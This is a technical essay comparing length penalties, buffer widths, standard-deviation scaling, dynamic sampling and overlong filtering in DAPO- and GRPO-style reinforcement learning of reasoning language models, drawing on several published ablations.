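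Li, Chen and colleagues address the reversal by weighting correct answers only against each other, so a long correct answer is reinforced less than a short one but never discouraged. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their method cut the average answer from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lost 2.6 per cent in accuracy. A group-relative method with a length penalty cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lost 7.1 per cent. The two methods also have different training objectives, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the reversal. None of the six methods in the comparison used DAPO's penalty.

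DAPO's penalty probably reverses fewer signs than these length rewards do. Vollmer's median split deducts half a point from the longer correct answers in every group it applies to, even if they are only 1,500 tokens long. In the DAPO runs, a correct answer lost nothing until it passed 16,384 tokens, and few answers to easy prompts are that long. Reversals should be more frequent when a developer sets the cap close to the length ordinary solutions need.

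### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The standard deviation cannot change the sign of an advantage, but it can make a tiny deduction as influential as a wrong answer. Consider a group of eight in which all answers are right and one has a deduction of $d$. The mean is $r_{\text{right}} - d/8$, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{7}/8$. The long rollout's advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{-\tfrac{7}{8}\,d}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,d} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

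If all eight answers in a group are correct and only one is overlong, the size of its deduction cancels out of the advantages. In DAPO, a correct answer loses 1/4,096 of a point if it is one token past the threshold and a whole point if it is at the cap, but its advantage would be −2.65 in either case. The other seven would each get +0.38. One wrong answer and seven right ones would have the same advantages without a length penalty. In a group of 16, the single overlong answer would get −√15, or about −3.87. If the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, the advantages shrink slightly for the smallest deductions.

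Reducing the penalty factor λ doesn't help in such a group, because λ cancels out along with the rest of the deduction. The slope matters only if several rollouts end in the buffer, and then only through the ratio of their deductions. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

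On hard prompts, the division can remove the penalty's effect. If one of eight rollouts is right and the seven wrong ones are all short, the right answer gets +2.65 whether it scores 1 or is penalized to 0 at the cap, so the penalty does not encourage shorter solutions. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a factor of 1, a right answer just short of the cap would still get +2.65, but one exactly at the cap would have the same reward as the wrong answers, and the group would contribute nothing to training.

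*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which applies GRPO to recommendation systems, explains why this issue rarely arises with a plain correctness reward. In groups of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all rewards are equal, so dividing by it changes little. Fractional rewards have no such lower limit, and in the paper's example, matching an item that one of 40 people named can earn the same advantage as matching one that all 40 named. DAPO's ordering margin keeps right and wrong answers at least 1 point apart, so the standard deviation of a group of eight containing both cannot fall below 0.33.

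The practical effect depends on the rewards. In one of the recommendation study's runs, a Llama model with fractional rewards and per-group scaling diverged after about 850 steps. A Qwen model trained normally once the method also controlled length. The paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results with graded, noisy rewards but made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones.

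*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found small differences when training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. After 80 steps, four variants of the advantage calculation were within 4 percentage points of each other, and the one that dropped both the standard deviation and the length normalisation beat the standard version by 0.3 and 1.8 points in its two runs. These experiments didn't use a penalty like DAPO's, which is exact rather than noisy but can still differ by tiny amounts between answers in a group.

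Without the division, the advantage would be proportional to the deduction. If only one of eight correct answers were too long, its advantage would be −0.875 at the cap and about −0.0002 one token past the threshold. Vollmer's batch-level scale also preserves these proportions, because it divides every group's advantages by the same number.

### Which groups does dynamic sampling remove?

DAPO divides by the standard deviation, but it also uses dynamic sampling to filter out the groups that this division distorts most. The filter is based only on correctness, so it discards the eight right answers in the example before DAPO computes the advantages.

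The filter also removes groups of eight wrong answers. Suppose seven are truncated and score −2, while one stops early and scores −1. Without a filter, the short wrong answer would get an advantage of +2.65, the same as a group's only right answer would get. Training would strongly reinforce stopping early on prompts the model cannot yet solve.

A filter that compares total rewards would instead keep a group of eight right answers with one in the buffer, because their totals differ. In verl, `filter_groups.metric` sets what the filter compares. The DAPO recipe uses `acc`, for accuracy, and lists `score`, `seq_reward` and `seq_final_reward` as alternatives. The documentation explains only `acc`, but the name `seq_final_reward` suggests that this metric includes the length deduction, in which case using it would let the −2.65 into training.

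NVIDIA's guide for NeMo RL describes a filter that keeps groups with a nonzero standard deviation, and Swift's dynamic sampling skips groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. With a plain correctness reward, both rules match DAPO's. With a length penalty, they match it only if the software computes the standard deviation before applying the deduction. A developer can test this with a group of correct answers, one of which ends inside the buffer. If the group stays in the batch, the filter isn't using accuracy alone.

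Switching the filter off affects these groups in much the same way as filtering on the total reward, because groups with identical totals contribute nothing in either case. The filter only replaces them to keep the batch full. Li, Wu and colleagues disabled group filtering to make their experiments easier to compare. With their eight rollouts per prompt and a threshold of 6,144 tokens, a single right answer of 6,200 tokens among seven shorter ones would get the full advantage of −2.65. Their standard DAPO runs still gave consistent results over three seeds, averaging 34.39 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.47. They did not run the same setup with the filter on.

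verl's documentation does list runs with and without dynamic sampling. On AIME 2024, the full DAPO recipe reached 52 per cent and the version without dynamic sampling 50 per cent. If the second run kept the length penalty, as its description implies, extreme advantages in all-right and all-wrong groups did not seriously damage it. The comparison covers one run of each, and the filter also affects how many useful prompts a batch contains, so the two-point difference cannot measure the effect of the penalty.

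Filtering on accuracy doesn't prevent the sign reversal in mixed groups. The earlier group with seven right answers and one wrong one passes the filter, and its long right answer still has an advantage of −0.90. The filter also removes all pressure to shorten answers on prompts that the model always solves, where a shorter answer is least likely to reduce accuracy. In *DAPO*, the share of such prompts kept rising during training.

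## How wide should the buffer be, and how steep the slope?

A developer who uses DAPO's penalty has to choose three numbers: the generation cap, the width of the buffer $B$ and the penalty factor λ. Width and factor together fix the slope, or the price of one more token:

$$\text{price}(|y|) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| < L_{\max} - B \\[4pt] \lambda / B, & L_{\max} - B < |y| < L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

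With the settings in *DAPO*, each token inside the buffer adds 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, to the penalty. Tokens below the threshold aren't penalized, but a 200-token check inside the buffer lowers the reward by about 0.05. Since the rewards for right and wrong answers are 2 points apart, such a check raises the expected reward only if it makes a right answer more likely by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

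Doubling λ and halving $B$ both double the penalty for each additional token in the buffer, but they affect rollouts differently. A rollout of 17,408 tokens is a quarter of the way into DAPO's buffer and loses 0.25. With λ = 2, it would lose 0.5 and a truncated rollout would lose 2. With a buffer of 2,048 tokens instead, it would lose nothing and a truncated rollout would lose 1.

### From a cliff to a flat charge

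As the buffer shrinks, the threshold moves up towards the cap and eventually passes the length of any rollout that finishes below it. Truncated rollouts still lose λ, whatever the width. In the limit, the ramp becomes a cliff:

$$\lim_{B \to 0} R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| < L_{\max} \\ -\lambda, & |y| = L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The correctness reward already drops abruptly at the length limit, because a truncated rollout has no answer to score. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models with a reward of 1 for right answers and a cap of 14,336 tokens. Answers grew until they hit the cap, and accuracy fell. The share of overlong answers then levelled off below 100 per cent, which suggests that the cap had begun to reduce lengths by itself. An abrupt drop in reward can therefore restrain length, but only after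 many rollouts have exceeded the limit.

A wider buffer doesn't shrink the drop in reward at the length cap. In DAPO, a right answer just below the cap scores about 0 and a truncated rollout scores −2, the same 2-point difference as without the penalty. The buffer can only reduce the number of rollouts that reach the cap.

At the other extreme, a buffer as wide as the cap puts the threshold at zero. The deduction becomes λ|y|/L_max, so every token adds the same amount to it. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this formula, with α in place of λ. With λ = 1 and DAPO's cap, each token would reduce the reward by about 0.00005, a fifth of the deduction per token in DAPO's buffer, but an ordinary answer of 3,000 tokens would lose 0.15.

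The choice between these shapes depends on how much accuracy improves with longer reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, measured this by perturbing the weights of a trained 24-billion-parameter model. The reward, excluding the length penalty, rose with the logarithm of the mean output length between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. On such a curve, each doubling of length adds the same amount to the reward.

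If each doubling of length adds 10 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.2 points of reward on DAPO's scale, then one more token at length $L$ adds about 0.29/$L$. The flat per-token penalty would outweigh this gain from about 5,900 tokens on. DAPO's penalty starts only at 16,384 tokens, where the gain has fallen to about 0.00002 per token, less than a tenth of the per-token penalty in the buffer. Under these assumptions, even a much gentler slope would stop the average length from growing past the threshold, so the position of the threshold matters more than the exact slope. However, these gains are averages, and a single rollout that is 100 tokens away from a right answer gains far more by continuing.

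### How many rollouts lose reward?

The effect of the width also depends on where rollouts end. With a cap of 20,480 tokens, for example, 90 per cent of rollouts might stay below 16,384 tokens, 8 per cent might finish at lengths spread evenly over the next 4,096, and 2 per cent might be truncated. Under DAPO's settings, the rollouts that finish in the buffer lose 0.5 on average and the truncated ones lose 1, so the mean deduction over all rollouts is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06.

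The table compares this with two ways of narrowing the buffer to 1,024 tokens and with a lower factor, assuming the model's behaviour stays the same.

| Cap | Threshold | Width | λ | Price per token | Finished in the buffer | Truncated | Mean deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.00024 | 8% | 2% | 0.06 |
| 20,480 | 19,456 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.00098 | 2% | 2% | 0.03 |
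| 17,408 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.00098 | 2% | 8% | 0.09 |
| 20,480 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.1 | 0.000024 | 8% | 2% | 0.006 |

If the cap stays at 20,480, the narrower buffer makes the slope four times as steep but halves the mean deduction. Truncated rollouts account for two thirds of the total deduction instead of one third, so the penalty is closer to one that applies only at the cap.

The average incentive to shorten answers is the same with both buffers, because the narrow one penalizes a quarter as many rollouts at four times the rate per token. With either buffer, the mean reward would rise by about 0.00002 if every finished rollout became one token shorter. The incentives are equal only because the example spreads the lengths evenly. But the incentive depends on fewer samples with the narrow buffer. If length were independent of the prompt, 74 per cent of groups of 16 would contain at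 least one finished rollout in the wide buffer, compared with 28 per cent in the narrow one. Long answers tend to cluster on hard prompts, so the real shares would be lower.

If the threshold stays at 16,384 instead, narrowing the buffer lowers the cap. Generation then takes less compute, but truncation rises from 2 to 8 per cent and the mean deduction from 0.06 to 0.09. Advice to "narrow the buffer" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which end stays fixed. *DAPO* adds the buffer on top of the expected length, so a shorter buffer would lower the cap there.

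A wide buffer also starts penalizing growing answers earlier. Suppose that answers to one kind of problem grow from 15,000 to 17,000 and then 19,000 tokens during training. With the cap at 20,480, DAPO's buffer deducts 0, 0.15 and 0.64. The 1,024-token buffer deducts nothing at these lengths, even though the last is only 1,480 tokens from the cap. If the rollouts for one prompt differ in length by several thousand tokens, many will miss such a narrow buffer, either ending before it or being truncated.

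### Why the right width changes during training

The same settings can be too weak early in training and too strong later. As long as every rollout ends below the threshold, neither the width nor the factor has any effect. If answers later grow until only 50 per cent end below 16,384 tokens, 40 per cent end evenly spread over the buffer and 10 per cent are truncated, DAPO's settings give a mean deduction of 0.30, five times the deduction in the first example. The penalty then applies to ordinary answers, and more correct answers can end up with a negative advantage.

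Mistral dealt with this by raising the threshold for Magistral Medium from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000, and it raised the cap as well. *Magistral* lists continued growth in answer length as one of the conditions its training stages had to satisfy. Longer answers needed more memory, so Mistral also cut the batch during training from about 8,000 rollouts to 4,000 and then 2,000. Magistral Small, which had first learned from Magistral Medium's reasoning, trained with a threshold of 32,000 tokens.

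Magistral Medium's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent over the whole training run. Mistral also made the problems harder as training went on and reported no comparison with a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the threshold.

Raising the cap doesn't always help. Yeo and colleagues compared context windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with the same number of training samples for each. The 8,000-token model performed best. They suggest that a model needs more training to make use of a longer window. However, their length reward changes over a range that grows with the cap, so longer windows also had gentler slopes.

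### Settings in published runs

Published buffers range from a fifth of the cap to two thirds of it. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the widest buffer, 2,048 tokens under a cap of 3,072. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, starts the penalty at half the maximum length. The table also gives the largest deduction as a share of Δ, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. A dash marks a value that the documented settings do not determine.

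| Source | Model | Cap | Width (share of cap) | λ | λ as a share of Δ | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 20,480 | 4,096 (20%) | 1 | 50% | 0.00024 |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 8,192 | 2,048 (25%) | 1 | 50% | 0.00049 |
| He, Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 3,072 | 2,048 (67%) | — | — | — |
| *MAGE* | language agents | — | half the cap | 1 | 5% | 2 / cap |
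| *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3 | — | threshold 16,000 to 32,000 | 0.1 | 11% | 0.1 / width |
| RLinf (example) | — | 20,480 | 4,096 (20%) | 0.1 | — | 0.000024 |

The penalty slope for RLinf assumes that its coefficient multiplies the length reward. The slope comes from an example configuration, not a reported training run.

*Magistral* uses the same ramp as DAPO but lowers the maximum deduction from 1 to 0.1. It also has a smaller gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, because a right answer earns 1 and a properly formatted wrong one earns 0.1. Relative to that gap of 0.9, the penalty is about four and a half times weaker than DAPO's. *MAGE* has the same maximum deduction as DAPO but rewards success with 10 and failure with −10, so its penalty is ten times weaker than DAPO's relative to the gap.

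The effect of a penalty also depends on how the algorithm scales advantages. Mistral subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch, so a small penalty stays small. In a group of eight right answers with one at the cap, the long answer would have an advantage of about −0.09 before that division, while DAPO's formula gives −2.65 for any λ. Mistral also tried dividing by the group's standard deviation and not dividing at all, and saw no significant difference in test results or in the growth of answer length.

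Anyone copying a width from one source to another should also check the notation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the ramp with an explicit λ but uses $L_{\text{cache}}$ for the threshold, the same swap as in Swift's old documentation.

### What happens when only the width or the factor changes?

Experiments that vary only the width or only the factor of DAPO's ramp are hard to find. The runs in the table come from different models, tasks and reward scales, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of either setting.

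The closest evidence on a wide buffer comes from He, Luo and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a given value. They ran DAPO with the length penalty, with overlong filtering, and with neither. The penalty produced the shortest answers but did not improve accuracy. They attribute the lack of improvement to reduced exploration.

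The buffer in that run started at 1,024 tokens, so it may have penalised ordinary reasoning. The correctness rewards were 1 and 0, so a factor of 1, as in DAPO, would have made the largest deduction equal to the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Either could explain the result. A second run with a buffer of 512 tokens, and a third with the same buffer but half the factor, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

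*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) used a penalty with a different formula and tested seven values of its strength parameter α, from 1 to 30 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 1 to 10 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Answers generally became shorter as α rose. The best results came at α = 2 on the smaller model and α = 4 on the larger one, so a good value for one model may not suit another.

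In the same experiments, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified the length penalty in groups where every answer was right. Answers shrank very quickly and training came to favour brevity over accuracy, so the developers gave up on GRPO. Moving the threshold can take the long answer in such a group out of the penalised range, which lowering the penalty's strength cannot do.

### Curved and scheduled penalties

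The price doesn't have to be constant inside the buffer. Yeo and colleagues use half a cosine wave that runs over the whole length of the answer:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right), \qquad L < L_{\max}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ is the reward at the cap, with separate values for right and wrong answers. The paper's notation passes these two values to the cosine function in reverse order, so copying it would swap the rewards at length zero and at the cap. In the main experiments, as length increases, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 and the reward for a wrong one rises from −10 to 0, while a truncated rollout gets −10.

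| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| just below 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 (truncated) | — | −10.00 |

For right answers, the price per token is

$$\frac{\pi\,(r_0 - r_L)}{2L_{\max}}\,\sin\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}$$

The cosine reward's slope peaks at about 0.00011 halfway to the cap and falls to almost nothing just before it. DAPO's ramp, by contrast, is flat for most of the range and reaches its full slope only near the end. The cosine reward therefore gives the model little incentive to shorten answers just below the cap, even though the reward for an answer that would have been right drops by 11 points at the cap.

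Yeo and colleagues gave wrong answers a higher reward the longer they were, to make the model think longer when it was unlikely to be right. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, so they added a separate penalty for repeated text. DAPO's ramp never rewards a wrong answer for being longer.

In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy more stable than a plain reward of 1 for right answers did, and test results improved. The two rewards differ in several ways, including how they treat wrong and truncated answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cosine curve itself helped.

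Yeo and colleagues also varied the rewards at the shortest and longest lengths. When the reward for right answers rose with length, from 0 to 10, answers grew explosively and the model became less able to stop within the limit. Two other versions shared the same rewards for wrong answers, but the reward for right answers fell with length from 6 to 5 in one and from 10 to 9 in the other. The version with the lower rewards led to longer answers, although the penalty per token for right answers was the same in both.

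They explain this as a form of risk aversion. When a wrong answer loses 10 points, a very short answer has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 62.5 per cent in the first version and 50 per cent in the second. The size of the correctness reward can therefore change answer length even when the length penalty stays the same. These runs used PPO. GRPO would remove part of the difference because it divides by the standard deviation.

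A scheduled penalty changes over the course of training as well as with answer length. ProRL v2, NVIDIA's method for long reinforcement-learning runs, uses what *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* calls scheduled cosine length penalties. NVIDIA applied the method to 1.5-billion-parameter models for more than 3,000 steps across five domains. Its developers, Hu, Liu and colleagues, present the scheduled penalty as a remedy for verbose answers. The method also includes dynamic sampling and periodic resets of the reference model, so its overall gains can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

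## Does the penalty improve training?

Few published experiments change only the penalty, and their results conflict. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 3 percentage points when Yu and colleagues added the penalty in training a 32-billion-parameter model, but fell by 5 points when another team added it in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two other studies found little difference between the penalty and simpler ways of handling long answers.

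### What DAPO's ablation measured

Yu and colleagues began with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that solved almost no AIME problems before training, then added one technique at a time. They report accuracy on AIME 2024 for each configuration, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The verl documentation lists later reruns of the last three configurations.

| Configuration | Accuracy in *DAPO* | Change in points | verl's rerun |
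|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | — | — |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | +6 | — |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | +2 | — |
| + Soft Overlong Punishment | 41% | +3 | 44% |
| + loss averaged over tokens | 42% | +1 | 50% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% | +8 | 52% |

Clip-Higher lets one update increase a token's probability by up to 28 per cent, instead of 20. Unlikely tokens can then gain probability faster, which keeps the rollouts varied.

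The paper's only measurement of the graded penalty is a rise from 38 to 41 per cent on AIME 2024. The test has 30 problems, each attempted 32 times, so the 3-point gain corresponds to 29 of 960 answers. Sampling new answers would typically shift the gap between the two scores by up to 2.2 points (one standard error), which is only slightly less than the gain itself.

Variation between training runs adds uncertainty, because Yu and colleagues report no repeat runs. Reruns by verl's developers scored 3, 8 and 2 points higher than the matching runs in the paper. Averaging the loss over tokens added 1 point in the paper and 6 in the reruns, while dynamic sampling added 8 in the paper and 2 in the reruns. The rerun that scored 44 per cent also used different hardware and software from the other two. Changing only the random seed would probably affect scores less, judging by the three closely matching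 DAPO runs of Li, Wu and colleagues. But a 3-point gain is within the range of differences between these two implementations of one recipe. All the reruns include the penalty, so they provide no second estimate of its effect.

The order of the additions also matters, because overlong filtering was added before the penalty and both change how training treats the longest rollouts. If the penalty had come first, it might have been credited with some of the 6 points attributed to filtering. Yu and colleagues tested neither plain GRPO with only the penalty nor full DAPO without it.

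It is also unclear whether overlong filtering was still on when the penalty was added. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze accurately quotes verl's documentation as stating that the best run did not use it. That statement covers most of the paper's experiments, so the developers must have switched filtering off at some point, although the plus signs in the table suggest that every technique stayed on.

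If the penalty replaced filtering, the 3-point gain measures the penalty's advantage over filtering. If training used both, the gain came mainly from the deductions on rollouts that finished inside the buffer. The 44 per cent rerun had no filtering, so that accuracy doesn't depend on combining the two.

### A run in which the penalty lowered accuracy

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JustRL* that small reasoning models need fewer training techniques than developers usually apply. Their recipe is GRPO with Clip-Higher, fixed settings, a response cap of about 15,000 tokens and no length penalty. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on the same problem set as DAPO.

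A second run added DAPO's penalty on the last 4,000 tokens. A third added both the penalty and a more lenient answer checker, which marks fewer correct solutions as wrong. Both runs lasted more than 3,000 steps.

| Run | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Base recipe | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| With the penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| With the penalty and the lenient checker | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. When it is very low, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical, so training has few alternatives to compare. He, Qu and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the model settle on shorter answers before it had explored which kinds of reasoning work.

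The 5-point loss is stronger evidence than DAPO's 3-point gain. It is more than twice the standard error from sampling the answers, and the curves stayed separated after about step 2,000. But each configuration again ran only once. The comparison plots show accuracy and entropy but not answer length, so they can't confirm that answers became shorter too early.

Entropy doesn't fully explain the results either. The two runs with the penalty had the same entropy but differed by 5 points in accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared batches of 768 and 2,048 rollouts. Entropy was nearly identical at each step, but the larger batch gave much better test results. Pressure towards short answers also doesn't always lower entropy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut rollouts off at 4,000 tokens and saw entropy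 rise after an initial drop once they had raised the clipping limit. The base recipe in *JustRL* already included a raised limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the different outcomes.

### Why would a penalty near the cap matter?

Without the penalty, answers in the *JustRL* run averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at first and 4,000 to 5,000 from about step 1,000. The penalty starts at about 11,000 tokens, so it would not affect an answer of average length.

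The penalty can affect many groups even when few rollouts are overlong. If one rollout in 20 is longer than 11,000 tokens and length doesn't depend on the prompt, a third of groups of eight contain at least one such rollout. Hard problems also produce much longer answers than average. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested the same 1.5B model before any further training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Its answers averaged 5,500 tokens on MATH, a broad set of competition problems, 11,620 on OlympiadBench and 16,916 on AIME 2024. The average AIME answer therefore exceeded the training cap in *JustRL*, so the penalty probably affected many rollouts on problems of that difficulty early in training.

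The recipe also has no dynamic sampling. He, Qu and colleagues cite an estimate that, for this starting model, about half of all prompts produce groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. Under the penalty, any such group that includes a rollout in the buffer trains the model on length alone, and GRPO's scaling gives even small deductions full strength.

This could explain much of the damage, but it doesn't explain why DAPO's result was different. Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling after the penalty, so their 3-point gain also came from a run without it. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

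| | *DAPO* | *JustRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32B base model | 1.5B model distilled from R1 |
| AIME 2024 before training | near 0% | about 30% |
| Answer length during training | mostly rising | 7,000–8,000 tokens, falling to 4,000–5,000 |
| Generation cap | 20,480 | about 15,000 |
| Threshold | 16,384 | about 11,000 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 8 |
| Overlong filtering | added before the penalty, absent from the best run | none |
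| Dynamic sampling | added after the penalty | none |
| Change with the penalty | +3 points | −5 points |

The starting length seems the most likely explanation. A base model has to learn to reason at length, so few of its useful answers are near 16,384 tokens early in training. By the time the penalty affects many rollouts, the model has already learned shorter solutions. The distilled model starts with long answers, so the penalty applies before training has shown which of its long checks and second attempts are worth keeping. Its answers also became shorter without a penalty, so the penalty had no growth in length to prevent.

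The accuracy gap opened about 1,000 steps after the average length had settled, so it is unclear whether the harm came from early penalties with a delayed effect or from the few long rollouts that remained. A run that switched on the penalty only after step 1,000 would distinguish between the two.

The test conditions may also have contributed. He, Qu and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer at evaluation, about twice the training cap. A model that had learned to avoid long answers would use fewer of those tokens.

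A third comparison fits neither result. In the 3-billion-parameter puzzle runs by He, Luo and colleagues, the penalty shortened answers without improving accuracy.

### Is it better to leave truncated rollouts out?

In DAPO's ablation, overlong filtering raised accuracy from 30 to 36 per cent. Yu and colleagues also say it made training more stable.

*Part I* tested filtering on Qwen3-8B and its base version with different length caps. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, but most of the benefit disappeared at 20,000. It shortened answers at the lower cap and lengthened them at the higher one. The study attributes the weaker benefit at 20,000 to truncated rollouts that repeat themselves and would never have finished.

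In *Part I*, filtering also reduced the share of truncated rollouts that repeated text endlessly. That share grew without filtering, but fell and stayed low with it. The proposed reason is that the model no longer learns from unfinished text as if it were a completed wrong answer, and so gets better at stopping at the right point.

kalomaze argues that developers should never filter. Nobody removes overlong answers when a model is in use, so training should not ignore them either. Filtering gives the model no reason to avoid running out of tokens, and because hard problems need longer reasoning, it removes more of the training signal from hard problems than from easy ones. The post recommends using DAPO's penalty without filtering, or simply scoring truncated rollouts as failures.

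The post also objects that DAPO's filter computes the advantages before it removes the truncated rollouts, so they still influence the group mean. But that influence preserves some pressure to finish. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is again $p\,a$, the probability of finishing times the accuracy of the finished rollouts. For a large group, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the update points in one of these directions:

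| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Direction of the update |
|---|---|
| Scored as wrong and kept in the loss | $p\,\nabla a + a\,\nabla p$ |
| Filtered, but still counted in the group mean | $p\,\nabla a + (1-p)\,a\,\nabla p$ |
| Filtered and removed from the group mean | $p\,\nabla a$ |

Here $\nabla a$ is the change to the model that raises accuracy fastest, and $\nabla p$ is the change that makes finishing more likely. If truncated rollouts still count towards the mean, filtering multiplies the pressure to finish by $1-p$, the share of rollouts that are truncated. The pressure therefore falls to 40 per cent of its original strength when 40 per cent of rollouts are truncated, and to 2 per cent when 2 per cent are. When so little pressure remains, answers can grow until truncation becomes common again.

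This fits the longer answers that *Part I* found at 20,000 tokens. It also fits *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a cap of 128,000 tokens and reports that filtering made answers grow longer quickly. It doesn't explain the shorter answers at 8,000 tokens, because filtering never adds pressure to finish.

Combining the filter with the penalty might avoid this problem. kalomaze concedes that a strong enough penalty could make truncation so rare that the filter hardly ever applies, but doubts that this will happen reliably, especially on hard problems. According to the post, many public implementations of DAPO keep the filter but leave out the penalty, so they lack even that safeguard.

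The post's practical example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Its developers called overlong filtering essential for stability, but later saw test scores fall while training rewards rose. They reported that increasing the batch from 32 to 128 prompts solved the problem. kalomaze suspects the filter caused the decline and thinks the larger batch may only have delayed it, but acknowledges that this can't be proved because too many other factors changed. The post contains no controlled experiment, so it relies on its argument about incentives. The reports of growing length support that argument better than Open-R1 does.

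### Is plain truncation enough?

A developer can also leave out both the filter and the penalty and score truncated rollouts as wrong. Du and colleagues chose this after finding that DAPO's penalty performed about the same, but they give no figures for the comparison. The treatment of truncated rollouts may also matter less with a cap as high as 128,000 tokens than with one of 15,000.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA instead used truncation to greatly shorten the answers of a model that already reasons at length. They set the cap at 4,000 tokens, far below the model's usual answer length, and gave truncated answers a reward of zero. With ordinary GRPO, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell steadily. They attribute the decline to the optimisation method rather than to truncation itself.

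They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, raised the clipping limit, and added dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling matters because nearly half of the prompts initially had no rewarded rollout among their 16, mainly due to overlong answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average length over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Average length before | Average length after |
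|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 34.4% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 55.6% | 7,747 | 2,405 |

With these changes in place, the researchers replaced truncation with three more elaborate length rewards: a cosine-shaped one and two from other work, L1-Max and Laser. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and length, but none was better on both. They conclude that the choice of optimisation method matters more than the shape of the penalty. This plausibly applies to DAPO's ramp too, but it is unproven because they didn't test that penalty.

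Accuracy can still fall under such a low cap. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with a cap of 6,000 tokens, answers became 55 per cent shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4 to 63.5 per cent. They blame the public training data, which may have been too easy for that model. Merging part of the weight changes back into the original model restored the accuracy and kept most of the reduction in length.

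The 1.5B model could also have improved much further. He, Qu and colleagues trained the same starting model to 52.6 per cent on AIME 2024, using a cap of about 15,000 tokens and 4,380 training steps. The results with a 4,000-token cap are therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants the highest accuracy.

Truncation does use less compute. Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that L1-Max and Laser need rollouts to run to their full length, whereas truncation stops them at the target. DAPO's penalty falls in between, because its buffer lets the longest rollouts run 25 per cent longer than they would under plain truncation at 16,384 tokens.

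### Interrupting the reasoning instead

Forced interruption makes the model answer before it runs out of tokens. When the reasoning runs too long, the software inserts a notice that time is up, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then writes its final answer in the remaining tokens. This directly reduces the noise from missing answers, because the checker has an answer to evaluate. Unlike the penalty, it doesn't lower the score of a long correct answer.

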